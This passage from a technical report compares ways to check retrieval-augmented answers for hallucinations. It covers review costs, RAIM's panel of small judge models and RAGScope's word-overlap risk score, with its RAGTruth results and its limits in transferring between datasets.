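Reviewing flags can also cost far more than running the checker. If a person paid $30 an hour spends one minute on each flag, reviewing GauntletScore's flags on RAGTruth would cost about $1,700 and reviewing Reader A's about $1,050. Running Astra on all 16,371 claims would cost about $146 at the average price in the cascade study. A more expensive checker can therefore be worth its price if it reduces false alarms, but a panel that raises more of them increases the cost of review, which is the larger expense.

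### Small judges and word overlap

A panel of small models can also replace an expensive one. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026. It combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. On eight benchmarks, it scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at about 1/64 of the price. It also uses the models' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member, which can help users decide whether to pay for all ten.

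In the cascade study, Jev alone came within 0.56 points of the frontier model at 1/187 of the price, so an operator should test a single decision model first. The two studies used different benchmarks and frontier models, so this result does not prove that one decision model is better than RAIM's panel. RAIM's main advantage may be that a company can run all the models on its own computers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, tested an even cheaper first stage that uses no language model. RAGScope measures how many of an answer's words and numbers appear in the context, along with other signs of overlap. One of its measures is

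uncovered share = 1 − (answer words found in the context ÷ all answer words)

where the program ignores common words such as "the". A small statistical model combines the measures into a risk score for the whole answer. The system can accept the safest answers, send the riskiest to a person and give the rest to a stronger checker.

The researchers tried this on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, of which 35 percent contained a hallucination. The last column is an estimate from their rates.

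| Risk score | Answers | Share hallucinated | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 270 | 74.8% | about 200 |
| Middle 40% | 1,080 | about 51% | about 550 |
| Lowest 50% | 1,350 | 14.1% | about 190 |

The first stage finds a good set of answers for people to review and halves the number that need more checking. But it would accept about a fifth of all hallucinated answers without further checks. For question answering, where hallucinations were less common, 6.7 percent of the accepted half were hallucinated. For texts written from structured data, the figure was 53.6 percent, so an operator would need a different policy for each task.

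RAGScope took 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, while an NLI model took 146 and Vectara's HHEM took 223. It also ranked the answers better than either, but the comparison disadvantaged both models by limiting their input. The NLI model received only three sentences of the context, and HHEM received only as much as fitted into 512 tokens.

Word overlap misses hallucinations that reuse the source's words. Sentence (e) of the meals answer, which gives a real date for the wrong limit, could easily receive a low risk score.

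The learned weights also failed to transfer between datasets. A simpler version of RAGScope, trained on five sources and tested on a sixth, had an average AUC of 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The uncovered share alone, which needs no training, scored 0.644. Training on 50 labelled examples from the new source raised the model's AUC to 0.665, and 200 raised it to 0.685. A company without labelled answers of its own would do better with the uncovered share. It should also keep auditing a sample of the answers that the first stage accepts.
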